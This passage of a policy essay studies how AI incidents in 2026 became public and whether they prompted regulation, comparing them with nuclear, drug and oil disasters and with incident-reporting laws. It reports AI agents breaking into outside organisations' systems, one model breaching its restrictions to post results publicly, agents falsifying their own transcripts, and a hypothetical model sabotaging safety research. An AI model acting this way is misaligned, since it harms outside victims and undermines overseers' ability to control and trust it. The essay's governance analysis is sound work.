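| Claude models entered three organisations' systems during tests, the earliest in April | July 23–24 | Anthropic, July 30 | At least three months for the earliest, including six days after Anthropic had identified all three | Before: none known. After: none known that concerned these breaches alone |
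| Gemini entered three companies' systems during tests in May | Google has not given a date | *The Wall Street Journal*, then Google, September 18 | About four months | Before: Google says it notified authorities, but which ones and when is unclear. After: none known that concerned these breaches alone |
| An OpenAI model broke restrictions during internal use, on unknown dates before July 20 | During monitored use, on unknown dates | OpenAI, July 20 | At least several weeks | None known before or after |
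| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki site earlier in 2026 | Unknown | Reuters, then OpenAI, September 5 | Unknown | None known before or after |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal on June 18 | About August 11 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, September 24 | 14 weeks, the last two after OpenAI had told the government | Before: officials closed the portal and briefed ministers. After: a taskforce, a parliamentary hearing and a promised law |

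### Breaches that Anthropic had missed

Anthropic found its three breaches because OpenAI's had become public. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began checking old test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the July attack. Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which a Claude model had entered a real organisation's systems. The test environments should have been offline, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided them. In the most serious case, Claude got into a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data.

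The earliest incidents had gone unnoticed since April. Once Anthropic started looking, it identified all three incidents within a day. It notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything. Neither Anthropic nor those two organisations could have alerted a regulator before late July, so it is not surprising that there was no known official action until then.

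The delay may still have allowed another incident to happen. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that a misconfiguration by Irregular also let Gemini reach the internet in May. If Anthropic had noticed its own problem in April and told Irregular, the firm might have checked its other clients' tests in time. The malfunction at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant was a similar missed warning, but the regulator and the manufacturer knew about it. An earlier alert would probably not have stopped the July attack, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a then-unknown software flaw, while the Claude models used a connection that was already open.

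Anthropic was also the first to describe its incidents. It called them closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend. It later signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation with wide access to transcripts and staff. The investigation lets outsiders check Anthropic's description, but Anthropic arranged it voluntarily and METR has no government powers.

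### Google's decision not to disclose

Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed the Gemini breaches on a Friday in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* had written about them. According to Engadget, Google had already told the affected companies but did not think the breaches warranted public disclosure because they had caused no harm. Google also said that in each case, Gemini had stopped once it recognised it was in a real company's system.

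Google may have known about the breaches since May or found them in a later search, as Anthropic did. Either way, it had known long enough to notify the companies and decide against a public statement. A spokesperson said Google had notified authorities. If that happened before September, some officials knew about the breaches before the public did. What they did with the information is unknown.

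If a company discloses only harmful incidents, other companies cannot learn from its near misses before someone is hurt. In July, Anthropic publicly urged other developers to review their tests. By mid-September, Google was one of the few AI labs that had not disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). Its rivals' disclosures had evidently not persuaded it to make its own.

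### A model that OpenAI paused and restored

The incident closest to a confined one happened while OpenAI was internally using a model built to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how the model kept looking for ways around its restrictions when earlier models would have stopped. In one case it got past a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. OpenAI paused internal access, developed new tests and monitoring based on these failures, and then restored limited access.

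In its post, OpenAI does not say when the failures or the pause occurred, only that access had resumed "several weeks ago". The company had therefore found the problem, dealt with it and restored access before it told the public. It does not mention informing a regulator.

One of the model's actions had been visible to outsiders. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of an experiment only on the company's internal messaging system, but it broke through its restrictions and posted them on a public code-sharing site. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but participants in a public contest to train a small language model efficiently had already seen the method, and six later record entries cited it. The participants saw a useful technical improvement and had no obvious way to tell that the model had broken its restrictions to publish it.

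OpenAI presented the episode as evidence that limited, monitored use catches problems that tests miss. That may be right, but outsiders have only the company's account to judge by. The post appeared on the same day OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably behind the July attack, so attention soon moved to that breach, which had an outside victim.

### The Medicare portal

In November, the Australian government, itself a victim, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, published in the Australian Computer Society's magazine Information Age, reconstructs the events from these documents.

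On June 18 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the breach around August 11, about eight weeks after it happened, while reviewing old test and training runs because of the July attack. It did not tell the Australian government for another four weeks, until it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The public learned of the breach two weeks later.

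OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had stayed silent for four weeks because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon also said that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

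Services Australia also treated the incident as a technical matter. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on September 15, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. They also informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about the incident until September 19, nine days after the email.

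Before the public knew about the breach, officials acted mostly to repair and secure a website. A briefing prepared for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, on September 18 stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. On November 10, Albanese promised a new AI regulator because of the breach, which had not become more serious in the meantime. Publicity probably explains much of the change, but senior ministers also learned of the breach a few days before the public did, and they might have wanted new rules anyway.

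The documents also show that the agency tried to control when the news came out. On September 18 an aide to Gallagher saw reports that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents overseas and asked whether the company would also publicise the Medicare breach. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. Birkland thinks officials lose this kind of head start when the public learns of an event at the same time as they do.

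When Albanese announced the breach on September 24, the government played down the damage. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and said the agents' contact with three other government sites appeared normal. By early October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, some of it non-public.

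But the head start did not protect OpenAI, because Albanese made the company's delay one of his main complaints. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that he said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called its use of a public mailbox unacceptable. A regulator that has failed to prevent an accident may share the company's interest in playing it down, but the Australian government was the injured party and could blame OpenAI. It still had to explain why its own systems had not detected the intrusion, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Details of the government's nine days of internal delay became public only on November 23, when it released the documents at a senator's request.

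Kwon appeared before the inquiry on October 6, less than two weeks after the announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he opened with an apology and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend. Kwon said the company would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. The week before, it had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI had changed its practice within weeks without a new law. Real-time monitoring made the faster notice possible.

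Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the Australian government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 with mandatory safety protections, and that the new regulator could impose significant penalties. Albanese said companies would have to report breaches, but the review his government had commissioned recommended only that it "consider" mandatory reporting, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not publish the review's findings. Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

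Australia still went further than the United States, where the speaker of the House and the president opposed quick action. Albanese led the response himself, and he had announced an office to coordinate AI policy earlier in the year. But Øvald expects a promise to legislate from the first policy window, and the bargaining over the bill's content is still to come.

### Disclosures to an audience already alert

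The harm does not easily explain the strong reaction in Australia. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier Australian breaches that exposed far more, including one in 2022 that compromised the personal and health claims data of about 9.7 million current and former customers of the insurer Medibank. The agent in the Medicare breach apparently accessed no personal records, yet The Straits Times reports that the breach dominated Australian headlines. Medicare is a prized national institution, and an AI agent breaking into a government website was new.

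The breach also became public after two months of news about escaped agents. Gallagher's briefing flagged it as sensitive partly because of "extensive media coverage and public discourse" about AI security incidents. In an August survey, before Australians knew of the breach, 44 percent saw AI as a risk and 17 percent as an opportunity. If the breach had been disclosed in June, it might have received only brief coverage as a story about an outdated statistics website. The case shows that a late disclosure can still prompt a government to act, but not that this one could have done so without the July attack.

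Publicity about the July attack had also led Anthropic and OpenAI to search their records. Without it, both companies might have overlooked these incidents for much longer. The earliest Claude breaches, the Gemini breaches and the Medicare breach all happened before the July attack but became public after it. Much of the apparent increase in breaches came from companies checking old records, but a newspaper reader could easily have concluded that AI agents began breaking into other organisations in July and did so more and more often.

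### Incidents that nobody can count

All the incidents in the table became public, and nearly all involved somebody else's systems. The public knows the details of only some incidents of this kind. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents in which its agents had acted in unintended ways. That figure leaves out incidents OpenAI had not found and those with no outside organisation to notify. If a model breaks its restrictions but stays on the company's own computers, there is no victim to contact and nobody outside the company who might notice.

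The developers' own searches cannot give a complete count either. OpenAI's review goes back only to November 2025. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had checked "hundreds of millions of transcripts" for breaches of Australian government websites and found none, but a member of parliament has no practical way to repeat the search. A developer can also miss a failure in its records or decide, as Google did, that it does not need to disclose what it found.

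The table also cannot show how long a typical incident stays hidden. It includes only delays that have ended, so it leaves out the incidents that companies have kept secret longest. For example, it would omit a failure from May 2026 that was still secret in December, even though that failure would already have been hidden longer than any incident whose delay the table can date. Any average would therefore be too low, by an amount nobody can calculate. Officials' inaction on undisclosed incidents is also impossible to interpret, because nobody knows which of them officials heard about.

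## What the visible disasters had that a confined AI incident lacks

Nobody outside the AI companies can study confined incidents directly, but the public disasters show which conditions helped an event lead to new rules. Some of those conditions could exist even if an AI failure stayed secret. The last column of the table marks which conditions a confined incident lacks by definition, which it may lack, and which do not depend on publicity.

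| Condition | Thalidomide | Three Mile Island | *Exxon Valdez* | Deepwater Horizon | Hugging Face attack | Confined incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside witness or victim | Patients and doctors | Residents and reporters | Alaskan residents | Gulf residents, workers' families | Hugging Face | Lacks by definition, unless the victim is unaware |
| Public and officials learn together | No, the FDA knew months earlier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nearly | Lacks by definition |
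| Images or identifiable people harmed | Affected children | Very little | Oiled birds and otters | Eleven dead, live video | Almost none | May lack |
| Culprit | Merrell | Metropolitan Edison | Exxon | BP | OpenAI, within a week | May lack |
| Continuing news | Yes | Yes | Yes, with further spills | Yes, for three months | Yes, with further breaches | Lacks by definition |
| Organised groups | Kefauver and his staff | Antinuclear movement | Environmental groups | Environmental groups | AI safety groups | Does not depend on publicity |
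| Ready proposal | Kefauver's bill | Only in part | Jones's bill | A safety rule, but no Senate bill until late July | FRONTIER Act | Does not depend on publicity |
| Institution able to act | FDA, with limited powers | NRC | Only Congress, on liability | Interior Department | No agency with comparable powers | Does not depend on publicity |
| Result | Law 87 days after the front-page story | Extensive agency rules | Law after 512 days | Agency rules, no major safety law | Bills, but no law by early December | Unknown |

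No single condition separates the events that led to laws from the others. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill met nearly every condition in the table, but Congress still passed no major safety law. In the thalidomide case, officials knew long before the public did, yet Congress acted faster than it did after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

The table also cannot prove that publicity is necessary, because it includes only events that became famous.

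### What each condition contributed

When someone outside the company witnesses an incident, the company no longer controls whether it is disclosed. Hugging Face took that decision away from OpenAI. But the witness has to understand what has happened, and Australia's Medicare agency was a victim for twelve weeks without noticing.

When the public learns of a disaster at the same time as the company, the company has no head start. Thalidomide shows that advocates can manage without this simultaneous knowledge if they are the first to tell the public. In a confined AI incident, only the developer can tell the public first.

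Continuing news coverage makes it risky for opponents of regulation to delay it, as the oil industry found after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. An incident that no outsider knows about creates no public pressure for regulation, so opponents don't need to delay it.

A confined incident may have no identifiable victims. Even when it does, they may be unable to complain because they don't know about it, as when a model reads customers' private data on the company's own computers. A confined incident may also lack a clear culprit. The developer is responsible for its model, but its staff may disagree about whether the model, an employee's instructions or a contractor's mistake caused the failure.

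Some evidence suggests that an identifiable culprit speeds up the response. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares self-driving cars with deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings). Uber suspended its tests within nine days of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The paper found no comparable self-regulation after the release of new deepfake tools, which anonymous users control. But the crash also had a victim and happened on a public street, so the culprit may not explain the difference.

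Groups, proposals and institutions can exist before an incident and without anyone hearing of it, but most of them are products of earlier publicity. The FDA could block thalidomide because of the 1937 poisonings. Smalley (2026) reports in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that the new House caucus on AI safety cited the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's disclosures at its launch, and that seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans.

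Publicity can also come without an accident. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse describes a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Kingdon would have counted the resignation as a focusing event, though Birkland's narrower definition excludes it.

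A confined AI incident could change nothing even in a country that already had campaigners, legislators with a drafted bill, and a capable regulator, because none of them would know they had a reason to act.

### Contained effects and secret knowledge

An incident is confined if knowledge of it never leaves the company's staff. Its effects can still spread beyond the company's computers, and an incident whose effects stay on those computers can still become public.

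The Medicare breach had effects outside OpenAI but stayed secret for the four weeks between OpenAI's discovery and its email to the agency. By contrast, most of the known failures of OpenAI's long-running model had stayed on the company's systems, but anyone could read about them once OpenAI had written about them.

An AI incident that affects outside systems leaves evidence in someone else's logs. If a model corrupts an experiment on its developer's own servers, the developer has all the evidence, so the incident can stay secret without anyone working to hide it.

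The distinction also affects whether the event counts as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, includes events in which an AI system "very nearly caused" real-world harm. Recent regulation tends to use narrower categories based on harm. A failure that staff caught and reversed might qualify for the database but fall outside a legal definition.

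### Two near misses that few people heard about

Industrial history gives a rough idea of what happens when only insiders learn of a near miss. In 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant while the reactor was running at 9 percent power, and operators closed it off after about 20 minutes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the operators had also wrongly interfered with the emergency cooling, the same mistake that later ruined the Three Mile Island reactor. Other plants received no effective warning about the Davis-Besse incident.

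The Deepwater Horizon disaster had a similar precursor. On December 23, 2009, gas entered the pipe between a North Sea well and the Sedco 711, a rig operated by Transocean, which also operated the Deepwater Horizon. Fox News' *safety warning preceded gulf rig blast* describes dark liquid spraying across the deck while workers ran for the lifeboats. The crew regained control before the gas could ignite. Nobody was hurt, and only three barrels of drilling fluid went overboard.

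Four months later the Deepwater Horizon exploded. The presidential commission on the disaster called the North Sea event an "eerily similar" near miss, according to OE Digital's *Macondo and the Presidential Commission*. It found that Transocean had not adequately passed on the lessons, according to Process Engineering's *Silent killer on Deepwater Horizon*. But Fox News reports that the near miss had prompted a memo and conference calls between executives and managers. Both accounts can be true if the warning did not reach the rig's crew. Federal chemical-safety investigators also thought the lessons could have helped in the Gulf, according to the Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012).

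In both industries, companies had useful information from near misses and failed to spread it. But investigators looked for these near misses because a disaster had followed. When a company learns from a near miss and prevents the disaster, nobody holds an inquiry, so the two cases can't show how often private learning fails.

### A worked example: sabotage inside a laboratory

Suppose a frontier developer uses an unreleased model to run experiments for its safety research. The model secretly changes some code so that a promising method for monitoring AI systems appears not to work. A researcher can't reproduce the results, checks the logs and finds the changes. The company suspends the model, repairs the code, retrains the model and resumes using it. About twenty employees know what happened.

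*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, lists sabotage of a company's safety work among the possible dangers of internal AI use. For people worried about losing control of AI, such sabotage could be more alarming than the Hugging Face attack, because the model would be undermining the research meant to keep later models safe.

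The sabotage is sudden, rare and a sign of possible harm, but the public and policymakers do not learn of it. It is therefore not even a potential focusing event in Birkland's sense, and so would fail at the first step towards a law. The company alone decides what to call it. Some employees might call it "sabotage" and others "a coding error", and they could disagree honestly, because a model's reasons for acting are hard to establish.

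The sabotage would get no news coverage, so advocates would have nothing new to cite. They could still warn that a model might do such a thing, but Engagious's focus groups suggest that a real event is more persuasive than a prediction. Members of Congress would not know whom to question, and the sabotage would not affect their hearings or votes.

A ready proposal would not necessarily help either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that a company offers to others and that earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. An unreleased model would meet neither condition. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour. It might not have covered even the attack that prompted it, which began in an internal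 test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. Congress could correct this, but members would first have to notice the gap.

The incident could still improve safety inside the company. Staff might restrict what models can edit or add independent checks on experiments. How much they learn depends on how hard they look for the cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong. It says every plane crash, by contrast, leads to an exhaustive investigation. The claim about AI companies is too sweeping for 2026, when outside investigators examined both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's breaches. But those investigations followed public disclosure, and twenty employees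 with a deadline might not ask for an outside investigation.

Small changes to the story would make it resemble real cases. If the company told a regulator in confidence, the regulator might do as little as the NRC did after Davis-Besse. If the company published a calm account weeks later, after finishing the repair, the reaction might resemble the one to OpenAI's post about its long-running model, which led to no known official action. A strong reaction would be more likely if the model had also entered a government website, because an elected leader would then have a grievance of his own.

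### Does releasing a model make its failures visible?

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) give a general reason to expect such silence. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI model inside the company, whether or not it ever releases the model. When a company releases a model, outsiders learn about it from users' complaints, researchers' tests, news reports and competitors' scrutiny. Kwon and Casper argue that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so information comes out only when the company chooses to share it.

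This creates a circular problem for regulators. To demand information from a company, they usually have to show that the law covers its system, but only the company has the facts that would show this. Kwon and Casper cite a 2025 federal bill that would let officials request a developer's code and data, but would penalise only systems that leave the developer's custody. A company could break that law for years without anyone finding out, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the system.

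The models that outsiders cannot see may also be riskier. Companies often use internal versions that do not refuse harmful requests, and may let them edit code or start training runs. Stix and colleagues add that companies have weaker incentives to make a model safe for their own staff than for customers, whose complaints could hurt sales.

Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep their best models to themselves for longer, because a model that can do AI research may be worth more in-house than on the market, and because releasing a model helps competitors. They had limited evidence that this was already happening. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and held back a voice-copying system for more than a year.

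The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. The Hugging Face attack and the Claude, Gemini and Medicare breaches all came from tests or internal use, yet they affected outsiders because the models could reach the internet. Kwon and Casper wrote before these events, and their claim that internal deployment produces no outside signals now looks too strong. Even an unreleased model can produce such signals if its actions reach beyond the company.

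An incident that crosses that boundary can still go unnoticed. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the Medicare agency and at least two of the three organisations that Claude entered did not. A release may also take time to produce clear signals. Thalidomide was on sale in West Germany for about four years before doctors linked it to birth defects, even though thousands of families could see the harm. The argument is most convincing for failures like the imagined sabotage, where the effects and the evidence stay on the company's servers.

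Kwon and Casper contrast AI companies with nuclear plants, where the NRC has inspectors on site, and drug companies, which must give the FDA detailed trial plans. Visible disasters did much to bring about both arrangements, Three Mile Island for nuclear plants and thalidomide for drugs. Regulators in those industries can now see some failures that the public cannot, but they gained that access only because earlier failures were public.

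### The dispute over warning shots

People who worry about AI disagree about whether a warning shot would help. Some expect it to prompt action because policymakers would take an abstract danger seriously once something concrete happened. *what convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that catching an AI system in an extremely harmful act would be enough if the act showed both impressive abilities and clearly bad aims. Weaker evidence, such as a model that occasionally writes insecure code, probably would not be, according to the post.

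Earlier and smaller AI controversies give this view some support. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) credits public incidents involving discrimination, secrecy and surveillance with several policy changes, including a law on AI in job interviews and a California law that requires some bots to identify themselves. But these were narrow rules about harms that people could easily understand.

One writer on AI governance looked for a better precedent in Three Mile Island and drew several lessons from it:

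- An accident can change public opinion quickly, even if people do not understand the technology.
- The attention an accident gets does not depend mainly on how much damage it does.
- Films, dramatic coverage and distrust of the company strengthen the reaction.
- Campaigners do better with allies and with proposals they have prepared in advance.
- Government rules may achieve little, while the industry may regulate itself more effectively.

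The nuclear record supports some of these lessons better than others. Support for new plants fell quickly but partly recovered within months. Distrust clearly mattered near Three Mile Island, but the effect of *The China Syndrome* is uncertain. The comparison with Davis-Besse is only partly consistent with the point about damage and attention, because only the Three Mile Island reactor was ruined.

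The lesson about self-regulation has the weakest support. Safety improved while both the NRC's new rules and the industry's own inspectors were at work, so the record does not show that the inspectors caused most of the improvement. Even if they did, an accident that filled the news for days is weak evidence about one that never reaches the news.

Other campaigners call the hope for warning shots a myth. They argue that an event warns people only if they already understand what it would mean, and that otherwise they will probably be confused, explain it wrongly and gradually accept the new normal. If AI-controlled hospital equipment killed patients, for example, one hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and most people might lose interest before investigators found the real cause. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, a post on the Effective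 Altruism Forum, adds that a warning can now be dismissed by opponents or "drowned in noise" before the public takes it in.

The first days after the Hugging Face attack fit this argument, since a presidential adviser used the attack to argue for fewer restrictions on AI. Thalidomide fits it less well. Newspaper readers did not need to understand drug regulation to be horrified by what had happened to the children. It was Kefauver and his staff who had to understand the problem beforehand, and they had a bill ready. Public preparation probably matters more for AI failures that injure nobody, because people then need an explanation to see why the event matters.

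Others doubt that a suitable event will happen in time. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that an AI system able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any survivable disaster would therefore come from a weaker system and might draw attention to the wrong danger. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies could say the world needs better AI to defend against pandemics.

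The supplement also expresses doubt that governments would act on even a clear warning. It notes that research on making viruses more dangerous largely continued after COVID-19, although scientists still disputed whether a laboratory leak had caused the pandemic. DeLeo and colleagues found that Congress's pandemic laws did little to prevent another pandemic, which supports this doubt.

Some of this pessimism now needs revision. The supplement predicted in August 2025 that further escape attempts would not be news and that a successful one would come too late to matter. OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, and the escape was news and left time to respond. The agents were not trying to take over the world, so their escape does not refute the argument about far more capable systems. The prediction of a weak response has been more accurate so far, at least in the United States.

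These arguments mainly concern events the public hears about. But the most persuasive evidence, according to the LessWrong post, would be a capable model caught acting on bad aims, and that is likely to appear first in a developer's own logs. The developer would then have to decide whether to publish evidence that could damage its reputation and bring stricter rules on its work.

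## Reporting laws, employees and outside victims as routes to public knowledge

A developer that finds evidence of a dangerous model in its own logs may not be free to keep it secret. The European Union and three American states now have laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents to officials. An employee, or an outside victim if there is one, may also speak out.

### What companies must report

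California's SB 53, which became law on September 29, 2025, was the first American state law on catastrophic risks from AI. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 closely follow it, and both take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act is much broader, but one part covers the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how their developers can comply.

The state laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident". California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

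- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that help determine a model's output.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. The law defines this risk as a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.
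- The developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) use the same list. The EU's reporting duty depends on a different term, "serious incident", which the Institute for Law and AI examines in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

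| Law | What counts | Models used only inside the company | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The four kinds above | Covered, if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | An anonymised, aggregated annual report from 2027 |
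| New York RAISE Act | The same four kinds | Covered, with the same threshold | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An anonymised, aggregated annual report from 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 (May 2026 text) | The same four kinds | Covered, with the same threshold | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | An anonymised, aggregated annual report by 2029 |
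| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The European Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Uncertain | "Without undue delay" | The European Commission's AI Office | The reporting article requires no publication |

The state laws apply to models trained with enough computing power, whether or not the company has released them. Each report must state whether the incident involved internal use. As written, the laws fill much of the gap that Kwon and Casper described.

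The imagined model that sabotaged its developer's safety research hurt nobody, so only the deception category could apply. For it to apply, the company would have to conclude that the model had deceived its staff and that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. LawAI says a developer cannot answer the second question with confidence. A lawyer could also argue that the model had interfered with research on monitoring, not with the monitoring itself. If the staff decided that the cause was "a coding error", the company would have nothing to report.

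Large developers must also send the three states a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could reveal a worrying trend before anyone is hurt. But in California developers choose which assessments to carry out, and LawAI points out that they can therefore limit what officials learn by looking less thoroughly.

### What officials can do with a confidential report

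All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislators explained that a report might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This concern is reasonable while attackers can still exploit a flaw. But in the same law's findings, the legislators also call "public-facing information sharing" a key instrument of transparency.

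A confidential report informs officials, but the company still knows about the event before the public does. The company writes the first description of the event, which in California need only be a "short and plain statement", and no victim or critic is there to dispute it. With thalidomide, the FDA and Merrell also knew before the public did.

Officials can still act on what they read. In California, the Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. A legislator who receives one could draft a bill or call a hearing. The Attorney General can also seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to report, but only if the state learns of the incident.

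But the state's emergency office cannot demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, and it has no authority to warn other developers exposed to the same failure. Those developers are in the same position as other nuclear plants after the malfunction at Davis-Besse. LawAI recommends that California let the office compel records and testimony, send confidential alerts to other developers, and quickly publish urgent findings in anonymised form.

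The public will get some information from the annual reports, the first of which California's law schedules for January 2027. They may include the number and kinds of incidents the office reviewed, but they will not name a company or describe an event in enough detail to identify it. These figures resemble the indicators that Kingdon thought often failed to move officials without a further push. They could still help advocates who now have no official count to cite.

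Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting, and that Democrats plan to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents once they control both chambers of Congress in January 2027. A subpoena can bring out documents that no reporting law covers, as the demand for the NRC's transcripts did in 1979. But a committee needs some reason to ask for particular records, and it has none if the incident has been kept secret.

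### Whether the EU's rules covered the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI reported the July attack to the AI Office. LawAI examined whether the law required the report, and the answer depends on several questions.

The first obstacle is that the definition of a serious incident, read literally, excludes the attack. The attack killed nobody, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing on the public record points to a sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. The drafters wrote the definition for AI products with a specific purpose, and the EU did not revise it when it added rules for general-purpose models.

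The Commission has tried to fix this through guidelines that count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed, has similar wording. Neither document binds a court, but only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has said it will follow its own interpretation.

The guidelines could still cover only attacks on a model, such as the theft of its weights, and not attacks by one. LawAI thinks they cover both, because they give "(self-)exfiltration" as an example, in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. The code also lists cyberattacks by a model among the risks developers must manage. The attack on Hugging Face was probably serious enough, since roughly 700 agents took part after escaping their isolation, and some falsified their own transcripts.

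The hardest question is whether the Act applied to the models at all. It generally covers models that a company has put on the EU market. The main model in the attack was internal, and OpenAI did not intend to release it. But the attack also involved agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released on July 9. The duty applies when a model leads to an incident "directly or indirectly", so Sol's involvement probably triggered it. A useful report would then have to describe the internal model too.

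LawAI's argument is careful, but it favours a broad reading at every step, and a company could defend a narrower one. It also relies on a released model having taken part. If the internal model had acted alone, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker. It would be weaker still for a failure inside the company with no cyberattack. LawAI wants the Commission to clarify whether near misses count.

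OpenAI's conduct shows how much room this leaves. In May 2026, its agents flooded the public registry for the programming language Ruby with hundreds of software packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported the breach of Australia's Medicare portal. It did not conclude that its agents were responsible for the July attack until July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack, so its report could not have reached the AI Office before the public knew.

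### The nuclear regulator's public reports

Congress chose a more open arrangement for nuclear power. Section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that created the NRC, requires the agency to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress, meaning unscheduled events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. For each event, the NRC must give the date and place, what happened, the probable consequences, the cause, and any steps to prevent a repeat. The reports were originally quarterly and are now annual.

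Before the annual report appears, the NRC must publicize the basic facts of an event, including the name of the place, as widely as is reasonably possible within 15 days of learning of it. California also sets a 15-day limit, but it applies to a company's confidential report to one office. A company covered by the nuclear rule would still know about an event shortly before the public did, but it would also know that an account giving the place and date was about to appear.

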